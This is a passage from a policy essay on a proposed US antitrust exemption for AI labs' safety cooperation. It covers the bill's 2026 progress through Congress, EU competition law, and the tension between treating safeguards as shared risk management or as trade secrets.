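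Another weakness is that the government would have to keep the notices from the public. Secrecy makes sense for the description of the risk, which might reveal a weakness to attackers, but much less for the scope of the restriction. If three labs have agreed not to release a certain kind of model until March, their customers and smaller competitors, whom a cartel would hurt, would have no way of knowing. The government could publish the scope and withhold the description of the risk.

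Congress has passed a more cautious antitrust exemption before. A section of the public health code, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 247d–7f. Collaboration and Coordination*, let companies cooperate on medical countermeasures against biological and similar threats. It required regular reports to Congress on how companies used the exemption and was due to expire 17 years after enactment. The Banks–Schiff bill has no expiry date and requires no such reports.

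Google and several think tanks, including the conservative American Compass, support the bill. Gale Slater of American Compass accepts that sharing between rivals can endanger competition but thinks the way the bill is written keeps that risk small.

### What happened to it

Reports disagree about whether the exemption got into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and which often carries unrelated measures.

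| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | Date on Latta's proposed amendment to the House defence bill |
| July 13 | Schiff and Banks submit an amendment to the Senate defence bill |
| July 14 | A vote to begin Senate debate on the defence bill fails, 50–46 |
| July 22 | The House passes its defence bill, 219–206 |
| July 23 | Sponsors introduce the exemption as a separate bill in both chambers |
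| September 15 | An anonymous source tells Bloomberg that the defence bill now includes it |
| September 17 | Semafor reports that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year |

The official record shows less than either report claimed. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate ordered the July 13 amendment "to lie on the table", which keeps it available for a later vote without adopting or rejecting it. The Senate then failed to start debating the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption before negotiations. The past tense, and the word "sought" in the headline, suggest that the exemption had since dropped out of the bill. Bloomberg's source may have meant only that the sponsors had attached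 it to the bill as an amendment.

The exemption had not become law by the start of December. Lawmakers were still arguing in late November over what the final defence bill should contain, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. If they leave the exemption out, the separate bills, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914, will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass one first. The sponsors would then have to start again in a new Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

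### Europe

An American antitrust exemption would not protect a lab from European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restrictions are indispensable and leave real competition.

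Joint work on a better filter could fit that exception. A 2023 EU regulation on research cooperation, which Felstead quotes, favours competitors who contribute complementary skills and lists quicker launches of new products among the benefits to consumers. An agreed delay would slow launches instead. The EU's AI Act provides another route. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and reduce their dangers, which sets a minimum for all of these developers without the labs having to agree on one.

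### One safeguard under two labels

A lab can tell a regulator that safeguards manage a shared risk, and then tell a competitor that the same safeguards are trade secrets. Amodei's two essays on pacing show a mild form of this inconsistency. In the second, quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This approach uses competition to spread good practice, whereas in the first essay he asks for relief from competition.

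The two requests are compatible because competition can spread a practice that recruits or customers reward, but it works badly for slowing down, since a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Different parts of one classifier can also fit the labels "competitive advantage" and "shared risk management". The harmless examples that spare biologists needless refusals are a competitive advantage, while the record of a jailbreak that works on five companies' models concerns a shared risk.

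The conflict becomes real when a lab treats the same part of its safeguards as both shared risk management and a trade secret. Suppose lab A tells the Justice Department that lab C's weak filter endangers everyone, and gets permission for a common threshold. C then asks A for the dangerous examples it needs to meet the threshold, and A refuses because they are valuable property. A has used the shared risk to justify a threshold that keeps C off the market, and trade secrecy to stop C from meeting it. A could test C's filter itself if it feared a leak, or it could charge for the examples. Refusing to do either would be good evidence for Ferguson's view.

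Under the exclusive-purpose test, such contradictions could end up in court, and a lab's claims to investors about the commercial value of its safeguards could become evidence. Those claims would do little harm to a lab that had given the safeguard away, because it would have given up something valuable to secure the cooperation. They would be much more damaging to a lab that had kept the safeguard while persuading its rivals to hold back their products.

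Distillation is the hardest case, because the labs have both a commercial and a safety reason to stop it. The bill lists distillation by the four countries as a security risk in its own right when it seriously threatens national security. An American start-up that copied a model would fall under the bill only if the copying created a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms. That limit should make it harder for the big labs to use the exemption against a domestic competitor, though a lab could still argue that any copy without safeguards creates such a risk.
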